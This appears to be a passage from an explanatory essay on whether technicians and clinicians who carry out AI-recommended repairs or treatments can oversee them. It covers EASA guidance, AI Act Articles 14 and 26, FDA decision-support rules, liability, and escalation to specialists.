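An executor can comply by checking the part number, the connectors and the final test, without judging the diagnosis. But if each signature covers only the latest repair, a fault can remain after any number of valid signatures.

Certifying staff also decide whether a defect seriously endangers flight safety, in which case the aircraft stays on the ground until somebody fixes it. For many defects they can consult the minimum equipment list, which the operator prepares in advance to set out what may be out of order in flight. They don't always need to understand an aircraft's electronics to ground it. The engineer in Denpasar grounded the Lion Air aircraft because the same fault kept coming back.

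### What Europe's aviation regulator proposes for AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 that gives two examples of machine learning in maintenance. One system plans corrosion inspections based on how airlines use each aircraft, and the other looks for damage in X-ray, ultrasonic and thermal images. The guidance lists the limits of human comprehension among the main challenges.

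In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) proposed that an AI tool in an approved organization should be qualified, meaning shown to be reliable enough for its task, if people rely on its output in safety-related work without fully and independently verifying it. The requirements should be stricter when the risk is higher. The tool may not need qualification if somebody does verify its output this way.

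A technician who installs whatever unit the AI names has not independently verified the diagnosis, and rerunning the same test would not change that, so the technician's signature cannot replace evidence about the tool. EASA wrote that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

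None of this is binding yet. In November 2025, EASA proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI, the first part of a two-stage proposal (Bailey, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). By September 2026, the agency was moving toward requirements for specific fields of aviation (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). EASA's June 2026 draft guidance also covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. In maintenance, that would leave nobody on site to stop a bad repair, so the evidence for the tool would have to be much stronger.

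### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

The AI Act's oversight duty applies to aircraft only indirectly. The Act requires the EU to take the duty into account when writing aviation rules, which is why EASA made its proposal. For most other high-risk AI systems, Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The article lists five things these people must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table compares these abilities with what an executor who sees only a fault code can do.

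| Article 14 | The executor |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice malfunctions | Can learn its known weaknesses, but cannot recognize most wrong diagnoses |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Can take a course, though awareness alone may not help much |
| Interpret the output correctly | Can look up the code, but cannot tell whether it is plausible |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Can refuse the repair, but has little basis for choosing when |
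| Interrupt the system with a stop button or similar | Can do this |

The executor could fully meet only the last requirement. But Article 14 puts the duty on the provider, and Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital or factory that named such an executor as its overseer would itself be breaking Article 26. It would have to appoint somebody else, or give the executor more information and a way to test the diagnosis.

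In practice, the organization may just send the executor on a course and record that oversight is in place. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) cite a warning that a human in the loop can become an "empty procedural shell". They also object that the Act gives no evidence for its assumption that oversight will work.

Adding a second person would not necessarily help. Article 14 generally requires two people to separately confirm each match made by AI that identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as faces. Manheim and Homewood point out that further review can catch a reviewer's slips, but not failures that reviewers lack the knowledge to recognize. A second technician can notice a loose bolt that the first one missed, but adds no check on the diagnosis if neither of them can judge it.

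Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as software that decides which emergency patients to treat first. For AI embedded in products, they apply from August 2, 2028, as Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, reports.

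The amendments also removed machinery from the AI Act rules that apply directly. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, explain that the European Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the separate machinery law. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee. The oversight rule that eventually covers a mechanic who repairs factory robots on an AI's advice may therefore differ from Article 14.

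### When a clinician can review the basis

US law exempts some medical software from regulation as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains the conditions. The software must not analyze medical images or signals. It must use medical information such as laboratory results and treatment guidelines, and it must support a health professional's judgment without replacing or directing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

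To meet this last condition, the FDA recommends that the maker name the intended user, identify the inputs, and describe in plain language how the software works and how well it performed in clinical studies. The output should show which facts about the patient mattered and which were missing. In one example from the guidance, a program suggests treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's data match the criteria in published guidelines. The professional can follow that comparison, so the program meets the condition.

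Another example that fails is a program that reads a patient's records, including the latest mammography report, and suggests what to do next. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but has not explained whether the training and test data were independent. The program also does not properly show which information it uses or which variables influenced the result. Even with such a large training set, the doctor therefore cannot tell whether the results apply to the patient.

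Software for urgent decisions also fails the condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device. The National Law Review notes that "time-critical" could cover many health care contexts.

Suppose a nurse uses the kidney program in a clinic with no kidney specialist. The FDA counts nurses as health professionals, but in its guidance it expects intended users to have enough time and training to understand the guidelines behind the recommendation. If most nurses don't, a program meant for nurses should fail the condition and count as a device. The FDA could then require the maker to provide evidence that the program is safe and effective. This rule suits an executor better than one that requires a personal judgment, because the nurse has to do nothing to comply.

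The condition has two weaknesses. A maker can name specialists as the intended users, and a short-staffed clinic can still give the program to a nurse. The condition also covers whether people can review the basis for the program's answers, but not whether they catch mistakes when they do. The CORA system showed dermatologists the passages behind its answers, much as the FDA recommends, and they still accepted many wrong ones. The FDA's guidance suggests usability tests only "in some cases".

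In effect, the FDA's condition and EASA's principle both require more evidence from the maker when the user can verify less. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems in addition to evidence of accuracy, so strong evidence does not remove the need for a competent overseer. Requiring both is safer if organizations can find competent overseers, but those that can't will be tempted to appoint someone in name only.

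### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. If the doctor accepts the AI's result, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. A doctor who overrides it has to document and justify the decision, and may be liable if the AI turns out to be right.

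Suppose an AI recommends biopsies for 100 patients, and the doctor thinks none of them needs one and is right about 90. Overriding the AI every time would spare those 90 a needless biopsy but delay the diagnosis of the other 10, and the doctor could have to answer for the delays. If the doctor always accepted the AI's results instead, few people would complain about the 90 needless biopsies, because the AI had recommended them. A doctor who wants to avoid blame will therefore accept results that seem wrong, even if overriding them would be better for patients as a group.

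*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents. It describes four conditions for effective oversight: knowing what the system can do, observing what it does, controlling it, and intervening in time. Many products offer only the means to intervene, such as a pause button, which does not help someone who cannot tell when to press it. Similarly, a flight-line technician can refuse to install a unit before the aircraft leaves but cannot see how the machine chose it.

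Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognize a person, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue that the people who design, make and deploy such a system should be accountable, not the driver. Without a record, though, the driver may be the only person whose actions anyone can reconstruct.

These arguments are plausible, but they do not show how often executors take the blame. The thyroid and forklift cases are hypothetical, and Passi and Singh studied a laboratory that tests AI agents, not people who had faced blame after an accident. Authorities sometimes hold an organization responsible, as when the repair shop lost its certificate after the Lion Air crash.

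### Why keep a named person

Those who want a named person to sign for each repair can reply that somebody has to be answerable. If no one signs, an investigator has nobody to ask what happened, and each company involved can blame another. A person who must sign also has a reason to report missing parts or an unclear manual.

The executor can also stop an action for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis. A nurse can notice that the patient in the bed is not the one on the screen, or that the patient has not consented. A technician can refuse to work on wiring in a thunderstorm or to install a spare with a damaged connector. The AI would not see some of these problems, so removing the person would remove a useful check.

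Nicholson Price, a law professor who studies medical AI, suggests defining such roles precisely. In an interview with the University of Michigan Law School, Price distinguished between asking a clinician to explain results kindly to patients and asking the clinician to double-check them. An executor may do the first job well but be unable to do the second. The executor can reasonably sign for identity, consent and workmanship, but if the same signature also covers the accuracy of the diagnosis, they must answer for something they cannot judge.

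Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight. Control is operational and prevents failures before or during an action. Oversight mostly works afterward or through policy, by finding failures, correcting them and giving people reasons to prevent more. A technician who can refuse a repair has some control over it but cannot oversee the diagnosis. An airline's reliability department can find a pattern of wrong diagnoses in the records, but usually too late to stop a particular repair.

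They also want organizations to document each check, including the risk it addresses, the conditions it depends on and the ways it can fail. An organization could record that a release signature covers installation mistakes, depends on the signer seeing the work, and does not cover wrong diagnoses. It would then have to name another check for wrong diagnoses.

Manheim and Homewood ask too much when they suggest that an overseer generally needs to understand a system's design, components and how they interact. By their own account, the basic requirement is being able to detect failures, and a reliability analyst can often do that by counting the faults that recur. Their paper reviews concepts and earlier literature, so it does not show which form of supervision prevents the most harm.

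### Making the maker pay

Makers of diagnostic systems have a financial reason to reduce errors if they have to pay for the harm those errors cause. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective when that seems likely. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so an airline could not use it to recover the cost of removing working radars.

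Liability works only if people can trace the harm to the machine. Suppose a system's wrong diagnoses cause ten injuries a year, each worth $100,000 in damages, and the maker could prevent them all by spending $500,000 a year on better sensors. If the maker has to pay for all ten injuries, the sensors save it $500,000 a year. If victims can trace only two injuries to the system, the maker pays $200,000 a year in damages, which is less than the sensors cost, so it has no financial reason to buy them.

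The directive is too new to have produced results. Experience with military contracts suggests that financial penalties are not enough by themselves. The F-16's limit on false alarms was hard to enforce because nobody could count them reliably. Manheim and Homewood add that companies have an incentive not to look hard for their own failures. They see this as a reason not to let companies keep accidents secret or settle claims without establishing fault.

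Passi and Singh recommend that organizations using AI agents insist on access to incident records and on an independent review. This would help with liability and protect the executor, who could show what the machine had recommended.

### Monitoring by the institution

According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, Price wants regulators to test medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians, so that approval does not depend on a doctor catching its mistakes. Experts would check random samples of the AI's work after it reached the market.

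One of Price's examples is an algorithm that detected pneumonia in X-rays. It performed well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others, because it had learned to recognize features of the first hospital's physical environment. A doctor looking at one X-ray would have had little chance of noticing this. Comparing results between hospitals would reveal it, even if no one understood the algorithm.

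Monitoring has the best evidence of the alternatives, but most of that evidence comes from maintenance, and successes such as US Airways' tracking of bad units were not controlled comparisons. Price also acknowledges that small or underfunded hospitals often lack the staff and expertise to test AI themselves. A regulator or a larger hospital would have to test it for them, and the larger hospital's results might not apply to their patients.

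### Stopping work and asking a specialist

EU law already protects workers who leave their post because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. That protection does not help a technician who doubts a diagnosis, because the danger would be to the passengers and the technician may have no proof. A right to stop work without justification would cover the technician. It would also remove some of the pressure on the endocrinologist, who has to justify overriding the AI but not accepting its result.

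There seems to be no direct evidence on whether letting workers stop a repair without first giving a reason helps them catch wrong diagnoses. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers accepted more wrong figures when rejecting one meant extra work, so making it easier to stop would probably lead to more stops, some of which would delay correct repairs. An organization could still ask for the reason afterward to learn what had worried the worker, as long as it did not punish people for weak reasons.

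What happens after the stop matters more. Take the technician from the override example, who doubted 30 of 50 wrong diagnoses and 19 of 950 right ones. By choosing other repairs alone, the technician reduced the number of correct diagnoses from 950 to 946. Now suppose that the technician sends all 49 doubtful cases to a specialist who is right 90 percent of the time:

- The specialist corrects 27 of the 30 wrong diagnoses.
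- The specialist mistakenly changes about 2 of the 19 right ones.
- The number of correct diagnoses rises from 950 to about 975.

The technician's doubts are the same in both cases, but they now help because someone better qualified chooses the repair. If the technician instead picked 49 cases at random, about 47 of the diagnoses would already be right. The specialist would introduce more errors than they corrected, and the total would fall slightly, to about 948. Escalating to a specialist who is less accurate than the machine therefore helps only when it is prompted by some sign of trouble, such as a returning fault or a pilot's complaint, which an executor can recognize without understanding the diagnosis.

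Price warns that a tool loses its value if a specialist has to check every answer, since places without specialists have the most to gain from it. In this example, the specialist sees only 49 of 1,000 cases, so one person could serve many clinics or air bases. But the specialist has to respond much faster than the service F-35 crews relied on.

The organization must also decide beforehand what happens while the executor waits. An aircraft can usually stay on the ground, at a cost. A patient with suspected sepsis may die if treatment waits for a specialist, so the hospital might tell the nurse to begin treatment at once and let the specialist stop it later. The nurse can follow that rule without judging the diagnosis, and the hospital answers for choosing it.
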